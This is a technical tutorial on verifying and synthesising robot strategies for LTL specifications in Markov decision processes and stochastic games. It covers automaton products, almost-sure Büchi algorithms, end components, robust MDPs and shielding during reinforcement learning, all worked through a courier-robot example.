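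The automaton reads the same word either way, so both conventions are correct, but the products differ. If the automaton reads the label of the state the robot is leaving, the product has 13 reachable pairs, and both $(B,q_2)$ and $(C,q_2)$ are accepting. The product also contains $(X,q_0)$ and $(X,q_1)$, where the robot is already on the stairs but the automaton has not yet entered the trap. A program that monitors for the trap would detect the violation one step late, which is a reason to check the convention before connecting two tools.

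### Why the product gives the right answer

The proof first matches the runs of $M$ with those of the product, then compares their probabilities.

Take any run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ of $M$, and define

$$p_0 = \delta(q_0, L(s_0)), \qquad p_{i+1} = \delta(p_i, L(s_{i+1})).$$

Then $(s_0,p_0)\, a_0\, (s_1,p_1)\, a_1 \dots$ is the only run of the product with these places and actions. Deleting the automaton states gives back the original run, so the runs of $M$ and of the product correspond one to one.

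On the word $L(s_0) L(s_1) \dots$, the automaton's run is $q_0, p_0, p_1, \dots$. It is accepting exactly when $p_i \in F$ for infinitely many $i$, which is the same as $(s_i,p_i) \in S \times F$ for infinitely many $i$. Since the automaton accepts exactly the words that satisfy $\varphi$,

$$s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots \models \varphi \iff (s_i,p_i) \in S \times F \text{ for infinitely many } i.$$

To compare the probabilities, let $\sigma$ be a strategy for $M$. Histories also correspond one to one, so $\sigma$ has a counterpart $\sigma^\times$ on the product that makes the same choices. If $h_i$ is the history up to $s_i$, and $\sigma(h_i)(a_i)$ the probability that the strategy then picks $a_i$, the probability that a run begins with $s_0 a_0 \dots s_n$ is

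$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \sigma(h_i)(a_i) \; T(s_i,a_i)(s_{i+1}).$$

The definition of $T^\times$ gives the corresponding beginning in the product the same factors. For instance, suppose the robot goes left, returns, fails once at "slow" and then succeeds. The product passes through $(C,q_0)$, $(A,q_1)$, $(C,q_1)$, $(C,q_1)$ and $(B,q_2)$, and under a strategy that always makes these choices, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in both models. The probabilities of all finite beginnings determine the probability of any LTL property of infinite runs, so

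$$\Pr\nolimits_M^{\sigma}(\varphi) = \Pr\nolimits_{M \times \mathcal{A}}^{\sigma^\times}\big(GF\,(S \times F)\big).$$

The equation holds for every strategy, including the best one. The argument does not depend on where the probabilities come from. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to models that specify only a range for each probability and let an opponent pick the value.

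The proof needs a deterministic automaton for one step, the claim that each run of $M$ has only one counterpart in the product. With a nondeterministic automaton, one run of $M$ can have both accepting and rejecting counterparts, depending on how the automaton's choices are resolved. Then only the maximum probabilities in the two models are guaranteed to be equal, and only if the automaton is good-for-MDPs.

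### Turning a product strategy into a program for the robot

A strategy on the product is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current pair $(s,q)$. Such strategies suffice for Büchi conditions on finite MDPs. On the original MDP, the same strategy depends on the history, because $q$ depends on the history. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) describes a policy for specifications of finite runs that is likewise stationary on the product but history-dependent on the original MDP.

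The history matters only through $q$, so a finite memory is enough. Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, defines a strategy by a set of memory elements, an initial element, an update function and a function that picks the next move. A memoryless product strategy $\sigma^\times$ provides all four:

- The memory elements are the automaton states $Q$.
- Before the first label, the memory is $q_0$.
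- When the system enters $s$, the memory changes from $q$ to $\delta(q, L(s))$.
- With updated memory $q$ in state $s$, the next action is $\sigma^\times(s,q)$.

The courier can use a strategy that picks "left" in $(C,q_0)$, "slow" in $(C,q_1)$ and "go" everywhere else it has a choice. Its program stores the automaton's table and one variable for $q$. Each time the courier arrives somewhere, the program reads the label, updates the variable and looks up the action. Without the variable, the strategy's rows for $(C,q_0)$ and $(C,q_1)$ merge, and the courier has no record of which place it must visit next.

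The program needs at most as many memory elements as the automaton has states. This bound applies to satisfying the formula, but not to satisfying it while also earning reward. For example, a robot might stay at the charger for twenty steps before it starts to alternate. It then chooses "stay" at some times and "go" at others in the same state $(A,q_1)$, so it needs a counter as well as the automaton.

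A learner does not have to build the product. Hahn and colleagues explain that the tool Mungojerrie builds it explicitly for model checking, but during learning only runs the automaton alongside the model. The learner then encounters the pairs of model and automaton states one at a time.

### Chance, an adversary or both

The product is often called a game, a word used for several models. These models can have the same states and actions but differ in who decides the outcome of an action.

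| Model | Who decides the outcome | Result for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | chance, with fixed probabilities | wins with probability 1 |
| Game against an adversary | an opponent, who may pick any possible outcome | cannot win surely from any state |
| Stochastic game | an opponent at some points and chance at others | depends on what the opponent can do |

In an MDP, the controller plays against what Hahn and colleagues call "blind nature". The outcomes do not depend on what the controller is trying to achieve. This is the right model for slipping wheels, noisy sensors and other disturbances whose frequencies stay the same. For winning with probability 1, the exact frequencies do not matter, but they have to be stable. Suppose the robot's wheels wore out, so that its $n$-th attempt at "slow" succeeded with probability only $1/(n+1)^2$. Every attempt could still succeed, but the probability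 that all of them fail would be

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

An MDP with a fixed probability for "slow" would be the wrong model for this robot.

An adversary can pick any outcome that the model allows, however unlikely, so the controller has to satisfy the specification on every run. The courier cannot win surely from any state of the product, including its starting state. If the adversary makes every "slow" fail and sends every "fast" to the stairs, a run can visit $(B,q_2)$ only at its start.

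The adversarial model is right when someone else has opposing goals, or when the designer has no good reason to believe the failures will ever stop. Wen and colleagues used a deterministic game of this kind. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) also takes the product of a game and a deterministic Büchi automaton, then turns a memoryless strategy on the product into a finite-memory one on the original game. If the courier's failures are due to chance, the adversarial model is too pessimistic, because it rejects every strategy on the basis of runs that have probability 0.

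It is worse to model a deliberate opponent as random. Suppose somebody blocks the corridor on purpose, and the designer sees that half of the attempts get through and enters 0.5 in an MDP. The calculation would give a success probability of 1, even though the person could start blocking every attempt tomorrow.

Some systems contain both chance and an opponent, and a stochastic game can model them. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, divide the states between the controller and the environment. Whoever owns the current state picks the action, and chance then determines the next state. The product keeps this division, so $(s,q)$ belongs to whoever owns $s$. The controller looks for the strategy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula against the worst environment:

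$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} \Pr\nolimits_{\mu,\nu}(\varphi),$$

where $\mu$ is the controller's strategy and $\nu$ the environment's. If the controller owns every state, this is an MDP again. Kwiatkowska recommends such games for autonomous systems that have to deal with others whose goals may conflict with theirs, such as cars on a motorway. In Mungojerrie's example, one player tries to escape another on a grid. Both choose their directions, but if no wall is in the way, chance decides whether a player moves one square or two.

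Suppose a caretaker decides before each "slow" how crowded the corridor is, so that the attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 or 0.1. Even if the caretaker always picks 0.1, the robot wins with probability 1. The caretaker can lower that probability only if he can remove a transition altogether, for example by locking the depot. He can then keep the robot out forever, and its probability of winning drops to 0.

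Bahmani and colleagues turn this into a general test for interval MDPs, which give each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability. They call such a model stable if every transition that can have a positive probability has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the states from which the controller can win with probability 1 are the same as in an ordinary MDP with the same possible transitions. The designer can therefore use the MDP methods even though an opponent picks the exact probabilities. The test checks each interval only once. They applied it to models of a drone and a space shuttle, the largest with almost 15 million transitions.

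If an interval contains zero and its upper bound is positive, the model behaves like a game. In an MDP, the best probability of satisfying a Büchi condition equals the best probability of reaching the states from which the controller wins almost surely. Bahmani and colleagues give an unstable example where this equality fails. One action leads to an almost-surely winning state with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses. If the controller takes another action, the opponent can always return it to the same state, so the controller may never reach that winning state. But the opponent loses if it does this forever, and the controller wins with probability at least 2/3 by repeating the action. A method that aims only for the almost-surely winning states would choose the worse action.

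### Why the choice of opponent restricts the automaton

A limit-deterministic automaton that works for every MDP can fail against an adversary. One example is a system with two places, labelled a and b, that starts at a. At each step, an opponent may leave it there or move it to b, where it stays forever. Every run satisfies $FG\,a \vee FG\,b$, so the controller doesn't need to do anything to satisfy the formula.

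The limit-deterministic automaton that Bozkurt and colleagues use for this formula can jump from its initial part to a state that accepts only a from then on, or to one that accepts only b. The controller chooses when and where to jump. While the system is at a, each of its options fails:

- If it jumps to "only a", the opponent moves the system to b.
- If it jumps to "only b", the opponent leaves the system at a.
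- If it keeps waiting, the opponent also leaves the system at a, and the run never reaches an accepting state.

The controller loses the product game although nobody can violate the specification.

Now suppose there is no opponent and the system moves to b with a fixed probability $p$ at each step. If $p > 0$, the controller waits until the system is at b, which happens with probability 1, and then jumps to "only b". If $p = 0$, it jumps to "only a" immediately. Either way it wins with probability 1, because $p$ does not depend on the jump. Waiting for b works even if an opponent picks $p$ at each step from the interval between 0.1 and 0.9, which is a stable model, but it fails if the interval starts at 0.

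Against an adversary, the automaton has to be deterministic or at least good-for-games, which means it can make its choices correctly from the past alone, whatever the opponent does. As Schewe and Tang (2023) explain in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, every deterministic automaton is good-for-games and every good-for-games automaton is good-for-MDPs, but neither converse holds. They also report that good-for-games Büchi automata are at most quadratically smaller than deterministic ones. A formula without a deterministic Büchi automaton, such as $FG\,a$, therefore has no good-for-games Büchi automaton either. For such formulas, a game needs a richer acceptance condition, and Bozkurt and colleagues use deterministic Rabin automata in their work on games. In the two-place system, a Rabin automaton only has to record the last letter and check that one of the two letters eventually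 stops occurring.

Ruling out guesses can make the automaton much larger, even if a deterministic Büchi automaton exists. Schewe and Tang construct a family of good-for-MDPs Büchi automata with $n+2$ states for which every equivalent deterministic Büchi automaton has at least $2^n/(n+2)$ states. For $n = 20$, that is 22 states versus at least 47,663. This family shows the worst case, and the increase may be much smaller for typical specifications. Still, a designer who models slipping wheels as an adversary could end up with both a far larger product and a specification that no strategy can satisfy.

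## Computing a strategy that wins with probability 1

The courier's failures at "slow" are due to chance, so its product is an MDP. The courier satisfies the specification exactly when it visits $(B,q_2)$ infinitely often. To find every state from which some strategy achieves this with probability 1, a solver starts with the whole product and removes states and actions that no winning strategy can use. The remaining states are the winning region.

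### The algorithm

$\mathit{Acc}$ is the set of accepting states of the product, and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from $s$ with positive probability.

```
W := all states
allowed(s) := all actions of s, for every state s

repeat
    R := states in W with a path to Acc through W, using allowed actions
    Lost := W without R
    while Lost is not empty:
        remove Lost from W
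        remove from every allowed(s) each action a
            for which Post(s,a) contains a removed state
        Lost := states s in W for which allowed(s) is empty
until the pass removed nothing

return W and allowed
```

A path may have length zero, so an accepting state counts as reaching $\mathit{Acc}$. The inner loop keeps a state as long as at least one of its actions remains, because the robot chooses which action to take. It keeps an action only if all the possible outcomes remain, since the robot can't control which outcome occurs.

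On the robot's product, the first pass searches backwards from $(B,q_2)$ and finds $(C,q_1)$, $(A,q_1)$, $(C,q_0)$ and $(B,q_0)$, in that order. The two storeroom states and the stairs state have no path to $(B,q_2)$, so the solver removes them. It then removes two actions from both crossing states: "rest", which leads to the storeroom, and "fast", which may lead to the stairs. The crossing states keep "left" and "slow". In the second pass, all five remaining states have a path to $(B,q_2)$, so the solver removes nothing and stops. This leaves 5 of the 8 states and 10 of the 17 state-action pairs.

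Other models need more passes. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that "slow" also ends on the stairs once in a thousand attempts. The first pass removes the same three states as before, but now it also removes the action "slow". In the second pass, only $(B,q_2)$ has a path to $\mathit{Acc}$, because it is already in $\mathit{Acc}$. The solver removes the other four states, which leaves $(B,q_2)$ without actions, so it removes that state too. The winning region is empty, even though a single attempt at "slow" is very unlikely to end on the stairs.

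The jumps of a limit-deterministic automaton need no special treatment, because the algorithm handles them like any other action.

### Why the result is correct

The solver never removes anything that a winning strategy could use. A strategy that wins with probability 1 from some state must also win with probability 1 from every state it can reach, since otherwise its overall probability of winning would be below 1. Suppose that the solver has so far removed only states and actions that no winning strategy uses. A strategy restricted to the remaining states and actions never visits $\mathit{Acc}$ from a state with no remaining path to it, so that state cannot be winning. An action that may enter such a state does so with positive probability, so no winning strategy uses it. A state with no actions left cannot be winning either. By induction, every removal is justified.

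We still need to show that every surviving state is winning. Let $d(s)$ be the length of the shortest path from $s$ to $\mathit{Acc}$ through surviving states and actions. In a state with $d(s) > 0$, the strategy picks a surviving action that can lead to a state at distance $d(s) - 1$. In an accepting state, it picks any surviving action. Since surviving actions lead only to surviving states, the strategy never leaves $W$.

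Let $n$ be the number of surviving states and $p$ the smallest positive transition probability. From anywhere in $W$, chance follows the shortest path all the way with probability at least $p^n$. The probability of missing $\mathit{Acc}$ for $kn$ steps in a row is therefore at most

$$(1 - p^n)^k,$$

which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. The strategy thus reaches $\mathit{Acc}$ with probability 1. After each visit the run is still in $W$, so the same argument applies again, and the strategy visits $\mathit{Acc}$ infinitely often with probability 1. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* gives essentially this proof. It also shows that a memoryless strategy without randomness is enough on the product, since the choice depends only on the current state.

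The robot's strategy follows from the distances:

| State | Distance to $(B,q_2)$ | Surviving actions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(B,q_2)$ | 0 | stay, go | go |
| $(C,q_1)$ | 1 | left, slow | slow |
| $(A,q_1)$ | 2 | stay, go | go |
| $(C,q_0)$ | 3 | left, slow | left |
| $(B,q_0)$ | 4 | stay, go | go |

In $(B,q_2)$ either action wins, but "stay" adds a step to every round. With "go", a round takes 5 steps on average, because three certain steps (to the crossing, to the charger and back to the crossing) are followed by an average of two attempts at "slow". From every state in the table, the robot has at least an even chance of completing a round within four steps, so the probability that it goes 40 steps without completing one is at most 1 in 1,024. The general bound is much weaker, because it is calculated as if every step on the path were as unlikely as the least likely transition.

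The proof needs the MDP to be finite. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017), in *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games*, show how an infinite MDP can cause problems, using the example of a gambler whose fortune has no upper limit. In each round, the gambler wins one unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4. A graph search finds a path to ruin from every state, but the probability of ruin from a fortune of $k$ units is only $(2/3)^k$, which is less than 2% for ten units. The shortest path to ruin grows with the fortune, so no single bound like $p^n$ holds for all states.

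### Why the probabilities do not matter

The algorithm only checks which transitions are possible (the support), not how probable they are. Two finite MDPs with the same support have the same winning region, and a memoryless strategy that wins in one also wins in the other. The designer can therefore compute the strategy without knowing how often "slow" succeeds.

van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, leave the numbers out of the model altogether and work with a graph. A state is winning if some strategy keeps an accepting state reachable from every state that the strategy itself can reach. They also write the algorithm as a nested fixed point. For accepting states, it uses the operator

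$$H(X,Y) = \{\, s \mid \exists a: \; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq Y \text{ and } (s \in \mathit{Acc} \text{ or } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap X \neq \emptyset) \,\},$$

and the winning region is

$$\nu Y.\, \mu X.\, H(X,Y).$$

$Y$ is the set of states not yet ruled out, which starts with all states and shrinks. For each $Y$, the set $X$ starts empty and grows backwards from the accepting states, using only actions that cannot leave $Y$. Once $X$ stops growing, it becomes the new $Y$. For the robot, $X$ gains one state at a time, in the order of the table above, so the computation also yields the distances that determine the strategy.

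The probabilities affect how long the robot takes. If "slow" succeeds with probability $p$, a round takes $3 + 1/p$ steps on average, or 5 steps for $p = 0.5$ and 103 for $p = 0.01$. Computing the winning region also still requires knowing which transitions are possible. For example, the slippery floor changes one probability from 0 to 0.001, and this empties the winning region.

Requiring probability 1 also avoids choosing a threshold. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis* points out that even where a lower probability would be enough, the right threshold is hard to determine because the model simplifies the real system.

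Sometimes the designer knows only a set of possible distributions for each action, and some of them may exclude a transition that others permit, so the support is uncertain too. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for deciding whether the agent can still win with probability 1 against the worst choice from these sets, and tests the algorithms on examples with up to thousands of states.

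### End components

A solver can also find the winning region through end components, which are parts of an MDP where a run can stay forever. An end component consists of a nonempty set of states $E$ and, for each $s \in E$, a nonempty set $\pi(s)$ of its actions, such that:

- every action in $\pi(s)$ leads only to states in $E$;
- every state in $E$ has a path to every other, using only these actions.

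Under any strategy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1. If a run takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, so the actions that recur forever cannot lead outside the states that recur forever. These states are also connected, since the run keeps moving among them. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes end components as capturing the whole limit behaviour of an MDP. A run satisfies the Büchi condition exactly when it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A state is therefore winning if, from it, some strategy reaches an end component containing an accepting state with probability 1.

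An end component is maximal if no larger end component contains it. When two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so each state belongs to at most one maximal end component. The robot's product has four maximal end components. One consists of the five winning states and their ten actions, and each of the other three is a dead end with its "stay" action. In general, the winning region can also contain states outside any end component, such as an entrance hall that the robot passes through once.

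Staying in the winning region is not enough to satisfy the specification, because the region contains smaller end components without $(B,q_2)$. One consists of the state $(A,q_1)$ with the action "stay". Another consists of the states $(A,q_1)$ and $(C,q_1)$ with the actions "go" and "left". A robot that stays in either of these end components forever violates the specification.

*INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) describes the usual algorithm for finding maximal end components. The algorithm first divides the graph into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states that can all reach one another. If an action can leave its component, the algorithm deletes the action and divides what is left again. On the robot's product, the first division puts the five winning states in one component. At both crossing states, "rest" and "fast" can leave this component, so the algorithm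 deletes these four state-action pairs. The component is still strongly connected afterward, so it is a maximal end component.

### Running times and measurements

Running times are usually stated for a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, in which each state-action pair has its own vertex. The robot's product has 25 vertices and 38 edges. One pass of the deletion algorithm takes time proportional to $m$, and every pass except the last removes at least one vertex, so the total is $O(nm)$.

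Most of this time goes into searching the whole graph again after each small deletion. An earlier algorithm reduced the bound to $O(m\sqrt{m})$, and Chatterjee, Henzinger, Joglekar and Shah reach the same bound with a simpler algorithm in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis*. If a group of states has just lost its last path to $\mathit{Acc}$, at least one of them must have lost an edge in a recent deletion. So when at most $\sqrt{m}$ states have lost edges, their algorithm searches forward from all of these states at the same pace. The first search to finish without meeting $\mathit{Acc}$ has found a set to delete, and the total work is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times the number of edges in that set. When more than $\sqrt{m}$ states have lost edges, the algorithm runs an ordinary pass. This can happen at most about $\sqrt{m}$ times, because more than $\sqrt{m}$ edges must be deleted between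 such passes.

Unlike the earlier algorithm, theirs also works symbolically. A symbolic algorithm stores sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram and processes a whole set at once, for instance by computing all its predecessors. Each such operation counts as one symbolic step. The classical algorithm needs $O(n^2)$ symbolic steps and the new one $O(n\sqrt{m})$. The paper reports these averages:

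| States | Classical: steps | New: steps | Classical: seconds | New: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30,731 | 3,478 | 78.8 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 103,977 | 6,622 | 563.7 | 40.3 |
| 20,000 | 306,015 | 12,010 | 3,974.4 | 186.4 |

At 20,000 states, the new algorithm was about 21 times as fast, but the test cases were random MDPs chosen to be difficult. The researchers generated many graphs, kept those on which all the algorithms needed many steps, and then made small random changes to them. The results may therefore be a poor guide to performance on models of real systems.

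The same paper presents a "win-lose" algorithm that identifies winning states as it runs, whereas the deletion algorithm identifies them only when it finishes. The win-lose algorithm repeatedly looks for strongly connected components that no edge leaves within the remaining graph. Such a component is winning if it contains an accepting state or has an edge to a state already known to be winning, and losing otherwise. If the designer only wants to know about the start state, the solver can stop as soon as it has classified that state. The optimised version took 217.4 seconds to run to the end on the 20,000-state graphs, slightly longer than the other new algorithm.

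The bounds have improved since then. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) reported that no linear-time algorithm was known for finding maximal end components. This step was the bottleneck, because once the components are known, finding the states that can reach a target with probability 1 takes linear time. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) presents a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is nearly linear. For symbolic computation, the algorithm in *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021) takes about $n^{1.5}$ symbolic steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and stores about $\sqrt{n}$ sets at a time.

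An algorithm with a better bound is not always faster in practice. Bansal and Singh compared three symbolic algorithms for maximal end components on 368 models from a standard benchmark collection, with a limit of four minutes per model. An algorithm with the $O(n\sqrt{m})$ bound solved 128 models, and the classical one, with a bound of $O(n^2)$, solved 149. Their own algorithm has the same bound as the classical one but deletes useless actions while it is still dividing the graph. It solved 168 models, including all that the other two solved, and was on average 3.81 times as fast as the classical algorithm on the 149 models both solved. The simpler method did better on these models, which are closer to practice than the random graphs of the earlier experiment. All three algorithms failed on more than half of the collection, so size remains a problem.

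Van der Vegt and colleagues avoid building the whole model by treating a system as a set of components connected by entrances and exits, like the floors of a building. For each entrance, their method records which sets of exits a strategy can use without losing inside the component, and whether the strategy may visit an accepting state on the way. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of exits, so their second algorithm refines one strategy step by step instead of listing all the sets. This algorithm runs in polynomial time.

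### What changes in a stochastic game

In a stochastic game, the solver can still work by deleting states, but a path to $\mathit{Acc}$ is no longer enough, because the opponent may refuse to follow it. So the backward search adds an opponent's state only if all its moves lead to states already found. It adds a controller's state if at least one action leads to a state already found, and a chance state if at least one possible outcome does. From any state the search does not add, the opponent can keep the run away from $\mathit{Acc}$ forever. When the solver deletes these states, it also deletes every opponent's state that has a move into them, since the opponent would take that move.

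When the caretaker decides how crowded the corridor is, both of his moves lead to a chance state from which the robot may reach the depot, so the search includes his state and the robot's five states remain winning. If he can also lock the depot, one of his moves leads straight back to $(C,q_1)$, which the search has not yet found, so the search stops at $(B,q_2)$ and the winning region is empty.

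*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) solves stochastic Büchi games in time $O(n^2)$. It uses an earlier translation into a game without chance, which increases the game's size by at most a constant factor. Memoryless strategies without randomness are still enough, as Kiefer and colleagues note for finite stochastic games. From each state where the controller cannot win with probability 1, the opponent has a single strategy that keeps the probability of the controller winning below 1 against every controller strategy.

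### If the start state is not winning

If the start state is not winning, the designer can maximise the probability of satisfying the specification, weaken the specification or change the model.

Maximising the probability of winning makes sense if the robot can fail before it reaches the winning region. Suppose the robot starts on a ramp outside the building and can get in by two routes. "Roll" takes it to C with probability 0.9 and to the stairs otherwise. "Lift" takes it to C with probability 0.97 and otherwise leaves it permanently stuck in the lift. Neither route wins with probability 1, so the deletion algorithm removes the ramp without ranking the routes. The maximum probability of winning from the ramp is 0.97, which the robot achieves by taking the lift and then following the table above.

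In an MDP, the solver only has to maximise the probability of reaching the winning region. It assigns a value of 1 to every state in the region and a value of 0 to every state that cannot reach it. For the others, it solves

$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s') \, x_{s'}.$$

These equations can have several solutions, because "stay" in a state that is neither winning nor lost gives only the equation $x_s = x_s$. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that avoids this problem by merging each maximal end component into a single state, dropping the actions that stay inside it, and adding an exit to a goal state if the run can satisfy the specification there.

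Unlike the winning region, this result depends on the exact probabilities. If the lift worked only 85% of the time, "roll" would be the better choice. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that maximises the probability a policy can guarantee when an adversary picks each distribution from a known set. The algorithm repeatedly evaluates the current policy against the worst case and improves it. On two benchmarks where the number of possible outcomes per action grows with the model, the implementation scaled much better than an explicit translation into a stochastic game. The translation was faster on a third benchmark, where actions have few outcomes.

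In the building with the slippery floor, every trip to B carries a small risk of ending on the stairs, so over infinitely many trips this happens with probability 1. The maximum probability of satisfying the specification is therefore 0. Every strategy achieves this maximum, so maximising the probability does not help to choose between them.

The designer can then find which part of the specification is responsible by re-solving the problem with parts left out. On the slippery floor, "never X, A infinitely often" can still be satisfied with probability 1, since the robot can go to the charger and stay there. "Never X, B infinitely often" has a maximum probability of about 0.998, because the robot can cross once and stay at B. Only visiting both A and B infinitely often requires endless crossings. Dropping "never X" would not help, because the robot cannot leave the stairs. A better change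 is to replace "infinitely often" with a finite target. The robot can complete 100 rounds without reaching the stairs with probability $(0.5/0.501)^{100}$, or about 0.82.

A change to the model has to match a change to the system, such as putting a gate in front of the stairs. The designer then removes the transition from "slow" to X and runs the solver again, which returns the original five states. If the designer removed the transition without building the gate, the proof would not apply to the real building. In a large model it may be hard to see where a gate is needed. Baier and colleagues compute small parts of an MDP that satisfy or violate a requirement on their own, which gives the designer a much smaller model to inspect.

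## Enforcing the safety part while the agent learns

The solver's strategy satisfies the whole specification but ignores the reward. To find more reward, a learner has to try other actions, including "fast". A program can enforce "never X" on every run by checking each action just before the robot takes it.

### The safe region

Let $\mathit{Bad}$ be the set of product states whose automaton state is the trap. The safe region contains the states from which some strategy avoids $\mathit{Bad}$ on every run. To compute it, the solver starts with all states outside $\mathit{Bad}$ and repeatedly deletes those with no action that stays inside the current set:

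$$Y_0 = S^\times \setminus \mathit{Bad}, \qquad Y_{i+1} = \{\, s \in Y_i \mid \exists a: \; \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq Y_i \,\}.$$

The sets only shrink, so in a finite product they eventually stop changing, and the final set is the safe region. This is the deletion algorithm for the Büchi condition without the search for accepting states. Every state in the final set has an action that keeps the run in the set, so a strategy can stay there forever. From a deleted state, every action can lead to a bad state or to one the solver deleted in an earlier round, so a violation can follow within finitely many steps whatever the strategy does.

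For the courier, $Y_0$ contains seven states, all except $(X,\text{trap})$. In each, some action keeps the courier among the seven, so the solver deletes no more states. The courier may take an action in a safe state if all the action's outcomes are safe. This rule permits 14 of the 16 state-action pairs in the seven states and blocks only "fast" in the two crossing states.

A strategy that starts in the safe region is safe exactly when it takes only permitted actions. These actions keep the robot in the region, while any other action may move it to a deleted state, from which a violation has positive probability. The strategy that permits all these actions is therefore maximally permissive, meaning that it contains every safe strategy, including those with memory or randomness. The robot can switch between safe strategies at every step and remain safe. The same is not true of liveness, because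 staying at the charger does no harm on any single step but violates the specification if the robot does it forever.

Any possible violation of a safety property has positive probability, so an MDP and a game with the same transitions have the same safe region. Researchers can therefore use games to build shields for systems that are actually random.

The storeroom states belong to the safe region, so "rest" remains permitted at the crossing even though it rules out the liveness part.

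### Planning ahead with a coarse model

A shield enforces these permissions while another program chooses the actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; AAAI 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems. They build a game from an automaton for the safety specification and a finite automaton that abstracts the environment by describing which observations can follow which actions. The system picks the actions, the environment picks the observations, and the shield permits every action that keeps the game in its safe region.

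One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The learner has to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how energy consumption depends on the water level.

The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank. It lets the agent close the valve only when the level is at least 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres. Neither rule is in the specification; both come from solving the game, which has 602 states.

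The shield needs only the part of the environment that matters for safety, so its size does not depend on the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues see this as an advantage over the method of Wen and colleagues, which cannot be combined with function approximation. In function approximation, a learner estimates values with a neural network or similar model instead of a table.

The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would lead to a violation of the specification with positive probability, whatever the learner did next. The actual environment may be more benign than that MDP. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the guarantee no longer holds.

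### Before or after the choice

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. At the crossing, the courier's list would contain "left", "slow" and "rest". A post-posed shield checks the action after the learner has chosen it, passes it on if it is permitted, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one.

A preemptive shield gives the learner an MDP with fewer actions, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here, provided it can handle a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. For a learner to converge under a post-posed shield, the shield's rule for picking replacement actions must stay fixed, because otherwise the learner's environment changes. With either shield, the learner generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the system's.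 For an invariant such as "never X", the system's state is enough.

With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the learner should record for a proposed action that the shield replaced. Suppose the courier proposes "fast" and the shield executes "left". If the learner credits "fast" with the result, its estimate for "fast" approaches 9, the same as for "left". The final policy may then propose "fast" at every visit, which is harmless only while the shield is running. The designer can instead penalize the blocked proposal, which teaches the learner to avoid it without visiting the stairs. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even then the final policy may contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

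Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, set the value of a blocked action to 0 and update the value of the executed action as usual. They prove that the values converge to the best ones achievable with the permitted actions if rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a value of 0 could make a blocked action look better than the permitted ones.

A post-posed shield can also accept a ranking of several actions and execute the first permitted one. The learner can then update its estimates for all the rejected actions in a single step.

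### What happens to exploration

Suppose the courier explores by choosing uniformly among the available actions. Without a shield, each decision at the crossing leads to the stairs with probability 0.025 and to the storeroom with probability 0.25. A preemptive shield reduces the first probability to 0 but raises the second to 1/3, because it removes "fast" and leaves only three actions to choose from. If the courier keeps exploring this way forever, it ends in the storeroom with probability 1, compared with about 0.91 without the shield.

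If somebody resets the robot after each episode, Q-learning with the shield still converges to a policy of staying at the charger, but the robot now avoids the stairs during training too.

Alshiekh and colleagues found in their experiments that shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. They computed the shields for two grid worlds in 2 and 0.6 seconds, and only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards. In a driving task with a neural network, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. However, the details of the shield mattered in the larger grid world, where the only shielded learner to find the optimal path was one that ranked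 three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones.

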